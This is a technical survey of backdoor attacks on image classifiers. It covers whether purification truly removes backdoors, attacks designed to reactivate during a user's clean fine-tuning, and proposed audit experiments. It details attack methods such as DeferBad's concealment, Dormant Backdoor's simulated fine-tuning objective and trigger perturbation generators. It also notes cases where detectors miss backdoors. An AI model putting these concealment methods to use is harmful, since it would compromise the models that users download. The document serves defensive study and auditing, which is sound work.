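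Lin and colleagues' remedy is to penalise large gradients during fine-tuning, because they found that neurons in backdoored models had larger gradients than neurons in clean ones. The new objective is

*L*(θ) + λ‖∇*L*(θ)‖,

where *L* is the error on clean images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the gradient of the second term exactly is expensive, so they approximate the whole update direction by

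(1 − α)∇*L*(θ) + α∇*L*(θ + *r*∇*L*(θ)/‖∇*L*(θ)‖),

with α = 0.7 and *r* = 0.05. This mixes the ordinary gradient with the gradient at a nearby point where the error is higher. With α = 1 it would be the basic form of sharpness-aware minimization. The penalty kept ASR below 3% for all four triggers and recovered about as much accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning.

Similarly, Shin and Park (2024) observed in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* that further fine-tuning often restored part of a backdoor that a model had learned and then unlearned. They give no figures for this.

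These findings apply most directly to pruning methods. ANP only sets weights to zero, so the remaining weights first get a chance to readjust when a later user fine-tunes the model. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST already train the model on clean images, and ASR is low when they finish. To bring the backdoor back, more training on similar images would have to reverse that result. This could still happen, because an ordinary user would train without the special terms that these methods add.

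### Forgotten photographs that a classifier recovers

Research on machine unlearning has shown a much larger recovery from harmless data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then used various unlearning methods to remove the influence of 500 of them. These were the most atypical tenth of the airplane class, the images that a network is least likely to classify correctly unless it has trained on them.

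The experiment had to use atypical images because a network can usually recognise a typical airplane photograph it has never seen, so high accuracy on typical images is not evidence of memory. The control, a model retrained from scratch without the atypical images, classified slightly less than half of them correctly. It played the same role as the clean model in a retuning attack.

The unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten images down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on the 49,500 images it was supposed to retain. With several methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, although the fine-tuning data contained none of them. The retrained model's accuracy on those images stayed the same. The models that recovered must therefore have kept information about the forgotten images in their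 weights.

The result was similar when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes. This makes it harder to argue that the models simply became better at recognising airplanes. Some methods held up better, and the distance that unlearning had moved the weights largely predicted which. This distance is

‖θ_original − θ_unlearned‖₂,

the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Methods that moved the weights only a little, such as relabelling the forgotten images at random, were the most vulnerable. Siddiqui and colleagues also examined the models on the straight line between the original and unlearned weights (linear mode connectivity). Resistant models tended to have a region of high error between the two, but distance was the more reliable predictor. One method that deliberately created such a region while moving the weights relatively little gave weaker protection.

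They tested the role of distance directly by adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning on the retained images for 100 epochs. Accuracy on the forgotten images was 45.75% before the attack meant to restore it and 58.59% after. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights during fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 41.75% to 66.14% when unlearning had run for 100 epochs, and from 94.50% to 99.28% when it had run for ten. Noise gave more protection than weight decay but left the model less accurate on ordinary test images, at 89.64% after the attack compared with 92.80%.

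The parallel with purification is close in some respects. In both cases a repair suppresses something the model learned, a simple test suggests success, and brief training shows that the information was still there. But several differences limit what the experiment implies about backdoors:

- The forgotten images have correct labels and resemble other images of their class. Training on the retained images rewards many of the features needed to classify them. Clean images contain no trigger, so nothing in them directly rewards a response to it.
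- Recovering 500 particular photographs is a matter of memory. A backdoor has to work on any image that carries the trigger, including images the model has never seen.
- The unlearning methods knew exactly which images to remove. Most purification methods do not know the trigger and might leave more behind.
- The attack used far more training than retuning does. Ten epochs on 49,500 images show the model 495,000 images, compared with 5,000 in the standard retuning attack on CIFAR-10.

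The experiment therefore shows that suppressed information can return even when no training example contains it. It does not show whether clean images would move a purified model back towards responding to the trigger. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the forgotten images returned less strongly when they replaced the retained images with test images the model had not seen, which is useful for designing a test of that question.

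### Backdoors designed to activate during fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning can activate a backdoor if the attacker has prepared the model for it. The attacker publishes a model that ignores the trigger, and the user activates the backdoor by adapting the model to a new task. In these attacks, the backdoor is inactive at first because the attacker made it so, not because purification was incomplete.

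A little calculus shows how this is possible. Let *g*_c be the gradient of the error on clean images and *g*_p the gradient of the error on triggered images labelled with the target label. A small step of clean fine-tuning changes the weights by −η*g*_c, where η is the learning rate, and so changes the second error by approximately

−η⟨*g*_c, *g*_p⟩.

If the gradients on clean and poisoned images point in similar directions, their inner product is positive and each training step on clean images strengthens the backdoor, even though none of them carries the trigger. *Hibernated Backdoor*, an attack from 2022, exploits this by training the model so that the two gradients share as much information as possible. An earlier attack, *Latent Backdoor* (2019), hides an incomplete backdoor in the early layers, which must stay fixed while the user's training connects the backdoor to the target class.

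**DeferBad** is Shin and Park's own attack. They first plant an ordinary backdoor, then train the model on triggered images with their correct labels, as in exact purification, but update only some of the layers. In networks with batch normalisation, they update the early layers and hold the stored averages used for normalisation fixed. In networks without it, they update the last layers. The updated layers learn to cancel the backdoor signal that the others still produce. Later fine-tuning disrupts this cancellation, and the backdoor works again.

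On CIFAR-10, concealment reduced the ASR of a BadNet backdoor in a ResNet-18 from 97.09% to 0.07%, and fine-tuning on clean images brought it back to 94.07%. This qualifies the good results of exact purification, because correctly labelled images with the real trigger did not prevent the backdoor from returning when only part of the network could learn from them. A defender who fine-tunes only a few layers to save computation could conceivably create the same fragile state by accident, though Shin and Park did not test this.

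***Dormant Backdoor*.** Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker had data resembling the user's. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, instead simulate the fine-tuning on ImageNet. Starting from the model they intend to publish, with weights θ_p, they take *k* ordinary training steps to reach simulated future weights θ′. They then adjust both θ_p and the trigger δ to reduce

*L*(*M*(*x* + δ; θ′), *y*_t) + λ_u *L*(*M*(*x*; θ′), *y*) + λ_s KL(*P*(*x*; θ_c) ‖ *P*(*x*; θ_p)),

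where *M* is the model, *y*_t the target label, *y* the true label and θ_c the weights of a clean model. The first term makes the trigger work after fine-tuning, and the second preserves accuracy on ordinary images. The third keeps the published model's output probabilities *P* close to those of the clean model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The attacker can optimise all this because θ′ is itself a differentiable function of θ_p.

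Li and colleagues tested the attack on a vision transformer that they fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. On Caltech101, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects and animals, clean fine-tuning raised ASR from 0.13% to 99.16%. ASR after fine-tuning also exceeded 99% on the other four datasets, although the attacker had used only ImageNet.

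In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) design an attack against users who fine-tune every layer on a different kind of image. They first compute a trigger that works on several simulated fine-tuned models but not on the original. They then train the model on both the trigger and the user's expected task. Finally, they suppress the backdoor by making another label outscore the target label by a fixed margin when the trigger is present.

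This reduced ASR from 99.51% to 0.01% on a ResNet-50 transferred from ImageNet to RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite photographs in 45 classes. Fine-tuning on clean images then raised it to 87.05%. Under the same conditions, Hibernated Backdoor reached 12.30% and Latent Backdoor 2.26%.

The table compares some of the results. "Before" means before the user's clean fine-tuning.

| Attack | Network | User's images | ASR before | ASR after |
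|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeferBad, BadNet | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.07% | 94.07% |
| DeferBad, SSBA | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.27% | 84.65% |
| DeferBad, SSBA | VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.60% | 48.54% |
| DeferBad, BadNet | ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.46% | 32.70% |
| DeferBad, BadNet | EfficientNet-B0 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.34% | 0.04% |
| Dormant Backdoor | ViT-B/16 | Caltech101 | 0.13% | 99.16% |
| Dormant Backdoor | ViT-B/16 | SUN397 | 0.24% | 99.67% |
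| Poison-then-Hide | ResNet-50 | RESISC | 0.01% | 87.05% |

DeferBad's weaker results on Tiny-ImageNet show that activation depends on the network and on how the user trains it. The EfficientNet backdoor in the table failed completely, but its ASR rose to nearly 30% when Shin and Park fine-tuned all layers. Activation also depends on the fine-tuning images. The ResNet-18 backdoor reached an ASR of 32.70% with ordinary Tiny-ImageNet images and more than 96% with images that had compression artefacts.

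For Poison-then-Hide to work, the attacker must correctly guess the user's task. Jin and colleagues prepared a model for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When the user instead fine-tuned it on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the trigger changed the prediction to the target label in only 0.04% of cases.

The two attacks with optimised triggers need a further control, which is to fine-tune a clean model and test it with the same trigger. A pattern computed to fool many fine-tuned models might also fool this one, even without a backdoor in its weights. This concern applies especially to the attack by Jin and colleagues, who compute their trigger before they implant anything. Neither the main results for Poison-then-Hide nor the comparison table for Dormant Backdoor includes ASR for this control. DeferBad is better evidence because its BadNet trigger is a fixed patch, and fixed patches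 have almost no effect on clean models.

### What clean fine-tuning does to an ordinary backdoor

An attacker needs such elaborate methods because clean fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor. Li and colleagues compared their attack with ordinary BadNets and Blended backdoors, which already worked before fine-tuning. The table gives their results when the attacker used ImageNet and the user fine-tuned on other datasets.

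| User's dataset | BadNets before | BadNets after | Blended before | Blended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 91.16% | 4.49% | 99.96% | 28.72% |
| Flowers102 | 99.51% | 20.58% | 99.89% | 32.89% |
| Food101 | 99.83% | 40.15% | 98.75% | 44.80% |
| OxfordPets | 99.40% | 56.98% | 99.02% | 86.15% |
| SUN397 | 97.92% | 63.58% | 99.18% | 64.57% |

ASR fell in all ten cases, but by very different amounts. Blended's ASR fell by less than 13 points on OxfordPets, perhaps because ImageNet contains many dog breeds and the model had less to learn. A second set of experiments, in which the attacker and the user worked with different classes from the same dataset, supports this explanation. Mean ASR after fine-tuning in those experiments was 82% for BadNets and 84% for Blended, compared with 37% and 51% in the table.

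The kind of backdoor also matters when the images come from the original task. In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, plain fine-tuning of the unpurified models reduced the attack success rate from 95.03% to 1.48% for BadNets, but only from 99.92% to 96.11% for Blended and from 97.86% to 74.79% for SSBA.

None of these models had been purified, so the figures may not apply to purified models. Fine-tuning changes the weights without regard to the trigger. This may break an active backdoor, but it may also activate one that other weights are suppressing, as in DeferBad.

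Jin and colleagues' experiments with different triggers are closer to the case of a purified model. They planted backdoors with ordinary patterns, such as random noise and waves, suppressed them in the same way as the backdoor with their own optimised trigger, and fine-tuned the models on clean images. Only the optimised trigger reached a high ASR. Fine-tuning on clean images is therefore not enough to bring back a suppressed ordinary backdoor, at least when the user trains the whole network on a new kind of image.

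### Purification followed by clean fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues also purified models containing their backdoor and then fine-tuned them on clean images. This sequence would worry a user, although the backdoor was built to survive fine-tuning.

They began with the fine-tuned ResNet-50, in which the backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.05%. Pruning inactive neurons reduced ASR to 20.13% but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%. When they trained the model further on clean images to restore its accuracy, accuracy returned to 92.38% and ASR rose to 47.63%. The starting ASR of 20.13% is too high to count as a successful purification, but the rise of more than 27 points is much larger than any in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

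MIMIC, a method that trains a new encoder to imitate selected information from a reference encoder, achieved a lower starting ASR. Its results depended on whether that reference was truly clean or was a pruned copy of the suspect model:

- With a clean reference, ASR was 0.33% after purification and 6.70% after clean fine-tuning.
- With the pruned copy, it was 2.89% after purification and 25.06% after clean fine-tuning.

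The second result is the clearest case here of clean images restoring a backdoor after purification, though its margin of ±17.53 points makes it imprecise. The first result is weaker than it looks because Jin and colleagues' standard ASR includes images of the target class itself. With 45 equally common classes, a good classifier would score about 2.2% without any backdoor. The purified model scored only 0.33%, so it probably had trouble recognising that class, and relearning it may explain some of the later rise.

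Some defences work. CLIP-Inspector, a tool for CLIP-type models, detected the backdoor in all five CLIP models and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 2.15%, with a clean accuracy of 95.07%.

### How to run the clean-only test

To test whether clean images alone bring a backdoor back, an auditor can run the standard retuning attack with its few poisoned images replaced by clean ones and everything else unchanged.

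The auditor must make sure the images are clean. If 5% of the original training set is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 images from it will contain about 50 poisoned ones, ten times the amount Min and colleagues used for BadNet. Checking the labels is not enough, because the LC attack leaves them correct. An auditor who planted the backdoor can exclude the poisoned images by their index numbers. Anyone else should use images from an independent source, though these may be less effective at reviving what the model learned.

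A useful test includes these models:

- the purified model
- a clean model that has gone through the same purification
- the backdoored model before purification, to show whether the same fine-tuning weakens an active backdoor
- a model with a DeferBad backdoor, to show that the test can detect reactivation at all.

The last model helps avoid mistaking a weak test for evidence of safety. If the fine-tuning leaves DeferBad's ASR near zero in a setting where Shin and Park restored it to 94%, the test is probably too weak, and a low ASR in the purified model is little evidence that the backdoor is gone. Measuring ASR before purification also helps identify the cause of a later rise, because an ordinary backdoor works at that stage and one designed to activate during fine-tuning does not.

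Five epochs on 1,000 images are a good starting point because they allow a direct comparison with the poisoned runs. But a real user may train for much longer, so the auditor should add a run on a larger clean set, such as 5,000 images or all those available, and record ASR after every epoch. A backdoor could return early and then fade as training continues, which a single measurement at the end would miss.

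The auditor should test different images and layers in separate runs. If backdoors behave like Siddiqui and colleagues' forgotten photographs, images from the original training set are most likely to bring the suppressed behaviour back, but new images are closer to what a user would have. The auditor should fine-tune the whole network in one run and only the last few layers in another, since DeferBad's results varied with the number of layers. For a pruned model, at least one run should allow the zeroed weights to change.

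Networks with batch normalisation also allow a preliminary check that takes very little compute. The auditor passes clean images through the model to update its stored averages, leaves all the weights unchanged, and then measures ASR. Shin and Park designed DeferBad to reactivate even when only these averages change.

To interpret the outcome, the auditor can retune the same purified model with zero, one, two and five poisoned images. Suppose ASR is 1% with no poisoned images and 90% with five, while the clean model stays below 2% in both runs. The purified model relearns the backdoor unusually easily, but clean data alone does not restore it under these conditions. If ASR is 60% with no poisoned images, a user could reactivate the backdoor without any further action by the attacker.

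All of this requires the trigger. Without it, someone who has downloaded a model from an unknown source can still fine-tune a copy on clean data and repeat any backdoor detection on the result, since a scan of the original may find nothing. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that turns every image into one class, gave a DeferBad model on CIFAR-10 a suspicion score of 0.672, compared with 0.778 for a clean model and 4.02 for one with an ordinary BadNet backdoor. Scanning after fine-tuning can also miss the backdoor. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse flagged only one of five models whose backdoor was by then active, and the true target class was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious.

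## Why a few poisoned images are enough

Retuning with the BadNet trigger on CIFAR-10 shows the model poisoned images only 25 times in total. At a 5% poisoning rate, this restored ResNet-18's attack success rate (ASR) to 100% after each of the five standard purification methods, but not after exact purification. The usual explanation is that purification leaves much of what the network learned about the trigger in place, so retuning only has to reconnect it.

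Two measurements support this explanation. The first is the ASR of models whose weights lie between the backdoored and purified weights, which indicates how far purification has moved the model. The second is a comparison of individual neurons' outputs (activations), which indicates whether the neurons that reacted to the trigger still do.

### The straight line between the backdoored and the purified model

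A backdoored model and its purified copy have the same list of weights with different values, so an evaluator can mix them. If *W*₀ stands for the weights of the backdoored model and *W*₁ for those of the purified model, the mixture is

*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*W*₀ + *tW*₁,

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. At *t* = 0.25, every weight is three quarters of its backdoored value plus one quarter of its purified value. Min and colleagues call this line of models the backdoor-connected path. No training takes place along it. They computed the mixture for each *t* and measured its error on triggered test images, which they define as 1 − ASR. The error is therefore near 0 at the backdoored end and near 1 at the purified end.

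The technique, linear mode connectivity, comes from research on networks trained from the same starting weights. Such networks often lie in one region of low error, called a basin, and every mixture of their weights also works well. When mixtures work badly, researchers say a barrier separates the networks.

A much simplified example shows what the path can reveal. Suppose the trigger affects the output through a single weight *w*. It adds *w* points to the score for "airplane", and a frog photograph needs 3 extra points before the model calls it an airplane. The backdoored model has *w* = 10, a standard purification method lowers *w* to −4, and exact purification lowers it to −25. Both purified models classify the frog correctly, so ASR does not distinguish them. Along the two paths the weight is

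- standard method: 10 − 14*t*, which equals 3 at *t* = 0.5
- exact purification: 10 − 35*t*, which equals 3 at *t* = 0.2.

To restore the backdoor, retuning must raise the weight by 7 points after the standard method and by 28 after exact purification.

Min and colleagues found a similar difference in real networks. In models purified by the standard methods, ASR rose above 20% once *t* fell below 0.5. The exactly purified model still had an ASR of at most 2% at that point. Its error on triggered images stayed high until *t* fell below 0.2, where more than 80% of each weight's value comes from the backdoored model.

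These curves are averages over the backdoor types and can hide differences between them, so a tester should also look at the paper's separate curves for each type.

Min and colleagues say that a barrier separates the backdoored and purified models and conclude that the two lie in different basins. They use "barrier" loosely. It normally means that the error is higher somewhere along the line between two models than at either end, but the purified model's error on triggered images is already close to its maximum. The backdoored model responds to the trigger and the purified model does not, so the response has to disappear somewhere between them, and the useful information is where that happens.

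Min and colleagues also tested models along straight lines in weight space between the exactly purified model and the models purified by other methods. Error on triggered images stayed high all along these lines, so by this test all the purified models share one basin. Yet only the exactly purified model resisted retuning, so being in that basin is not enough to protect a model. They infer that the standard methods stop too early, at the first weights that give a low ASR, and that these weights are still close enough to the backdoored model for a short retuning run to restore the backdoor.

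### Why the clean images do not hold the model in place

Nearly all the images in the retuning set are clean, but they don't keep the model where it is, probably because the backdoored model, the purified model and mixtures of the two all classify ordinary images about equally well. When Min and colleagues measured error on ordinary images along the line between the two models, they found almost no barrier for any purification method.

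Moving back towards the backdoored model therefore costs little on the clean images. Suppose that a small move in this direction raises the training error on each clean image by 0.001 and lowers it on each poisoned image by 5. (The training error has no upper limit, unlike the share of misclassified images.) For the BadNet retuning set, the total changes by

995 × 0.001 − 5 × 5 = 0.995 − 25 ≈ −24.

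In this example, the five poisoned images easily outweigh the 995 clean ones. The numbers are invented, and the training error may not be as flat as the curve for misclassified images. But the example fits the earlier finding that models kept their clean accuracy while the backdoor returned.

However, the single-weight example doesn't explain why real clean models resist retuning. A model that had never seen the trigger would have *w* = 0 and would need only 3 points to call the frog an airplane, fewer than either purified model, so it should be the easiest to poison. Something other than the position of one weight must make clean models harder to poison than purified ones. The likely reason is that a clean network has no neurons that detect the trigger.

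In the example, let *d* be how strongly the early layers detect the trigger, so that the trigger now adds *w* × *d* points to the score for "airplane". A training step on a poisoned image changes *w* in proportion to *d*. If purification has left the detector intact, with *d* = 1, a step might raise *w* by 0.1 and the score by 0.1. In a clean model with *d* = 0.01, the same step raises *w* by only 0.001 and the score by 0.00001. Training would first have to build a detector in the clean model, and a few poisoned images allow little progress towards one.

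On this account, retuning works quickly because the purified model still has the trigger detector. Researchers often call what is left after purification residual backdoor features. Measurements along the path can't show whether these features exist, because they don't include activations.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu concluded that backdoors lie dormant after purification. They based this on a score they call the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares the purified model with the backdoored model and a clean model in three steps.

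1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons whose activations change most when the trigger is added to an image.
2. Run triggered images through all three models, record the activations of the neurons in those positions, and calculate how similar the purified and the clean model's activations are to the backdoored model's.
3. Rescale the similarity in each layer so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0, then average over the layers.

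The similarity measure in the second step is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* hold the activations of two models, with one row for each image and one column for each activation value, and subtract from each column its average. In its common linear form,

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Take one neuron and three triggered images, with activations of 8, 10 and 12 in the backdoored model and 2, 4 and 3 in the purified model. Subtracting the averages leaves (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 0). The products sum to 2, and the squares sum to 8 and 2, so CKA is 2² / (8 × 2) = 0.25.

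If *S*_P is the purified model's similarity to the backdoored model in a given layer and *S*_C is the clean model's, the coefficient is

BEC = (1/*N*) Σ (*S*_P − *S*_C) / (1 − *S*_C),

summed over the *N* layers. Suppose a network has two layers. In the early layer *S*_C = 0.80 and *S*_P = 0.95, which gives 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. In the late layer *S*_C = 0.20 and *S*_P = 0.70, which gives 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. The coefficient is the average, about 0.69. By this measure, the purified model is closer to the backdoored model than to the clean one, whatever its ASR.

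The rescaling makes some layers' scores very sensitive to small differences. If *S*_C were 0.98 in the early layer, raising *S*_P from 0.985 to 0.995 would raise that layer's score from 0.25 to 0.75. This is most likely in early layers, which tend to respond to edges and colours in any network.

Zhu, Liang and Wu tested six purification methods against seven backdoor types on CIFAR-10, at a 10% poisoning rate. They report that the coefficients, which they give only in a plot, stay high even where ASR is almost zero. The coefficients also differ between methods with the same ASR. FST and SAU reduced mean ASR to 2.40% and 2.09%, but FST's coefficient was notably high, while those of SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU were relatively low.

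Their explanation is that SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU resemble adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand the worst disturbance an opponent could apply, whereas FST mainly disrupts the backdoor by resetting layers. The neurons that detect the trigger could then survive in the rest of the network. This is hard to reconcile with FST's design, which was meant to make the feature extractor rearrange its features.

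### What similar activations can and cannot establish

CKA ignores the size of the activations, so the coefficient can be high even if the purified model reacts only weakly to the trigger. If purification reduced the three activations in the example from 8, 10 and 12 to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, CKA would be exactly 1, even though the neuron's output had fallen by 90%. Subtracting the averages also removes any amount that the trigger adds equally to every image's activation, which could be a large part of the effect of a fixed patch.

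Pictures of the activations are partial evidence against this objection. Zhu, Liang and Wu displayed the outputs of the last four convolutional layers, with the neurons most sensitive to the trigger first. These neurons showed the same bright activations in the purified model as in the backdoored model. A tester could measure this similarity by reporting how much the trigger changes each neuron's activation in the purified model, as a share of the change in the backdoored model.

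The purified model may also score high because it was made from the backdoored model, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Purification starts from the backdoored weights, so neuron 57 in the purified model is a modified version of neuron 57 in the backdoored model. In a separately trained clean model, neuron 57 may do something entirely different. The purified model could therefore score higher than the clean model even if purification had removed the backdoor completely. To check this, the tester can repeat the calculation with neurons that do not react to the trigger. If they score as high as the trigger-sensitive ones, the coefficient mostly reflects the fact that one model was made from the other.

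The coefficient should also predict which models are easy to reactivate. Zhu, Liang and Wu found a strong correlation for most backdoor types, but their reactivation attack altered the trigger, not the weights. Each correlation compares only six purification methods, some of which had failed. Neural Cleanse, for example, left the Blended backdoor's ASR unchanged at 99.76%. A model with a working backdoor will score high on both measures, which strengthens the correlation but provides no evidence about backdoors that purification had disabled.

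The scores do not match the retuning outcomes well. The table compares them with Min and colleagues' retuning results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over four triggers at the same 10% poisoning rate.

| Method | Backdoor existence coefficient | Mean ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| FST | Notably high | 91.9% |
| FT-SAM | Relatively low | 78.2% |
| I-BAU | Relatively low | 99.2% |

I-BAU has a relatively low coefficient but the highest ASR after retuning. In the 2026 study of ten backdoor types, SAU, which also had a low coefficient, had the highest mean ASR after retuning among the four standard methods. The comparison is rough because the studies used slightly different networks and settings, and the FT-SAM models came from different implementations. Still, it doesn't support using the coefficient to predict the result of a retuning attack. Retuning changes the weights, so it might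 need only a small part of the old detector, and a score averaged over all layers could easily miss that part.

Similar activations also do not necessarily mean that a usable backdoor remains. The early layers might still detect the patch while the later layers can no longer turn that detection into the target label. The conference slides by Zhu and colleagues contain some evidence that what remains of the backdoor is usable. Altered triggers that worked on purified models produced activations similar to those the original trigger had produced in the backdoored model, and unlike those produced by a general pattern computed to fool the classifier.

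### Whether retuning follows the path

The path evidence is also incomplete, because fine-tuning need not follow a straight line. Retuning could reach a high attack success rate (ASR) by changing the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 in a direction mostly unrelated to the one that leads to the backdoored model.

A tester can check this with measurements on models that a retuning experiment produces anyway. If *W*_R stands for the weights after retuning, the cosine

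⟨*W*_R − *W*₁, *W*₀ − *W*₁⟩ / (‖*W*_R − *W*₁‖ ‖*W*₀ − *W*₁‖)

is 1 when retuning moves the model straight back towards the backdoored weights and 0 when it moves at right angles to them. Two random directions among 11 million weights have a cosine of around 0.0003, so even a value of 0.05 would be far above chance. The cosine for a run on clean images alone should serve as the baseline, since ordinary fine-tuning might also lead partly back. Min and colleagues do not report this measurement.

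The tester can also draw a new line from the retuned model to the backdoored one. If ASR stays high along the whole line, retuning has probably brought back the old solution. A fall in the middle would suggest that the network now recognises the trigger differently.

Another difficulty is that *t* is a fraction of the path, not a distance. Suppose one method moves the weights by 20 units and the backdoor returns at *t* = 0.5, while another moves them by 10 units and the backdoor returns at *t* = 0.2. Measured from the purified end, the backdoor is 10 units away in the first model and only 8 in the second, although the second curve looks safer. Min and colleagues plot their curves against *t* without giving the path lengths. In related work, Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted whether forgotten photographs would return.

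The comparison between exact purification and the standard methods also shows only a correlation. Exact purification differs from them in using the real trigger, which could make a model resistant for reasons unrelated to its position on a line. BTI-DBF may not fit this correlation. Min and colleagues write that its path curve resembles that of exact purification, although BTI-DBF failed retuning, but elsewhere they mention notable discrepancies between the two. The resemblance they describe is on the lines between purified models, where error stayed high for every method, so it may have no bearing on distance from the backdoored model.

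The exceptions among the retuning results would better test whether position on the path explains resistance. After ANP, for example, the Blended backdoor returned at poisoning rates of 5% and 10% but not at 1%. If position explains this, ASR should stay low at the 1% rate until *t* is very small and rise much earlier at the other two rates. Min and colleagues plotted paths at all three rates but did not compare them with the outcomes of individual models.

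### Experiments that would test the cause

To show that closeness to the backdoored model makes a purified model vulnerable, an experiment has to vary the distance and keep other things equal. The exactly purified model makes this easy. Its ASR is still at or below 2% at *t* = 0.5, so the tester can retune the mixtures at *t* = 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, all of which start with a low ASR, on the same images. The mixtures differ only in how much of the backdoored model they contain. If ASR after retuning rises steadily as *t* falls, closeness matters. Equal resistance in all four would be evidence against the path explanation.

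The reverse experiment starts from a model purified by a standard method and moves it beyond the end of the path, for example to *t* = 1.2. This may reduce clean accuracy somewhat, so a fair control is a copy of the purified model moved equally far in a random direction. If the direction away from the backdoored model is what matters, only the model moved in that direction should gain much resistance.

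The natural way to test whether residual features explain why the backdoor returns so quickly is to silence the trigger-sensitive neurons in the purified model before retuning it. A control copy should have the same number of randomly chosen neurons silenced in the same layers. If the backdoor returns only in the control, the trigger-sensitive neurons were necessary for the quick recovery.

Silencing neurons can fail in a residual network such as ResNet-18, because shortcuts carry information around groups of layers. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to measure the drawbacks of backdoor defences, reports that in an earlier version of its experiments, masking the last convolutional layer changed almost nothing because the signal bypassed it through the shortcut. The corrected version masks the output after the shortcut has rejoined, and it reapplies the mask after every training step because retuning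 could otherwise switch the silenced neurons back on.

Replacing activations in the retuned model would show whether the revived backdoor uses the neurons that were originally sensitive to the trigger. The tester runs each test image through the model without the trigger, then with it, replacing those neurons' activations in the second run with their values from the first. If ASR falls from 100% to near zero, the revived backdoor depends on those neurons. If ASR stays high, retuning has built another route to the target label.

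The same tools could also help settle whether exact purification removes a backdoor or immunises the model. In the simplified example, removal means the detector *d* has disappeared, while immunity means *d* is still there but the weight *w* is strongly negative. Both give a low ASR and a path on which the backdoor returns late, but the trigger-sensitive neurons would be active only if the model were immunised. Zhu, Liang and Wu did not include exact purification among their six methods.

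### Evidence from lengthening the path

Min and colleagues have come closest to testing cause with path-aware minimization, a purification method they designed to push the model further from the backdoored weights along the path. On ResNet-18 with the Blended trigger, they raised the setting for the size of this push from 0.1 to 0.9. Error on triggered images rose along the path, and ASR after retuning fell from 33.29% to 0.30%. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated methods, because the training images and the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

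The method seems to work partly because it trains the model to withstand weight changes specifically towards the backdoored model. Its training images, which come from BTI-DBF, cannot alone explain its success. The backdoors still returned when Min and colleagues combined BTI-DBF with sharpness-aware minimization, which also trains the model to withstand weight changes, but not specifically those towards the backdoored model.

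However, the larger push also lowered ASR before retuning from 6.33% to 1.00%, and clean accuracy from 94.03% to 91.99%, so it may have purified the model more thoroughly in general. The method also calculates its updates at a point partway back to the backdoored model, which trains that part of the path to classify triggered images correctly. The high error on the path, meaning low ASR, is therefore partly what the method trains for. The resulting model might resist retuning because it is further from the backdoored model, or because nearby points in that direction now have low ASR. Reporting the path length for each setting would help to separate these explanations. If the length hardly changes while ASR after retuning falls from 33% to near zero, distance cannot be the reason.

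## Reactivating a backdoor without changing the model

An attacker who can only send images to a purified classifier cannot retune it, because retuning changes the weights, but can still alter the images. In 2024 two groups published attacks that make a further small change to a triggered image so that a purified model outputs the target label again.

These attacks are harder to interpret than retuning. Small computed changes to an image can make almost any classifier give a wrong label, even one that never had a backdoor. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. When a purified model mislabels one, the attack may have reactivated the old backdoor, or it may only have exploited this common weakness.

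### Imitating the retuned model

Min and colleagues start by retuning the purified model, which gives them two versions of it. Shown a frog with the trigger, the purified version outputs "frog" and the retuned version "airplane". They then train a small network, the generator, to change the image so that the purified model outputs what the retuned model outputs on the unchanged image:

min over θ of E[KL(*l*(*W*_ra; *x*), *l*(*W*_p; *x* + εφ(θ; *x*)))].

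Here *W*_ra and *W*_p are the retuned and the purified weights, *l* is the model's scores for all classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The generator φ outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each colour value in the image. With ε = 16/255, no colour value can change by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. The training set has 500 clean and 500 triggered images. The two models give similar outputs on clean images, so the generator learns not to change those outputs.

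In this form the perturbations also fooled a clean model, and Min and colleagues suspected that the generator was partly producing adversarial examples. They therefore added a second term,

α*L*(*f*(*W*_e; *x* + εφ(θ; *x*)), *y*),

where *W*_e is the exactly purified model and *y* the correct label. The term penalises any perturbation that makes the exactly purified model misclassify the image. It stands in for a clean model, which an attacker may not have. The weight α was 0.1 for LC and 0.2 for the other triggers.

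On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate, the perturbations raised the average attack success rate (ASR) against the five standard purification methods by 66.13 percentage points, from about 2% to about 68%. The retuned models that the generator was imitating had an ASR of 91%. Perturbed clean images rarely received the target label, and perturbed images had little effect on clean models, with or without the trigger.

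### Which steps need more than queries

Min and colleagues describe the attack as working "solely through model querying". That is true of its last step only.

| Step | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Retune the purified model | The purified model's weights |
| Train the generator | Gradients through the purified model, and so its weights |
| Make the exactly purified model | The backdoored model, the trigger and some clean images |
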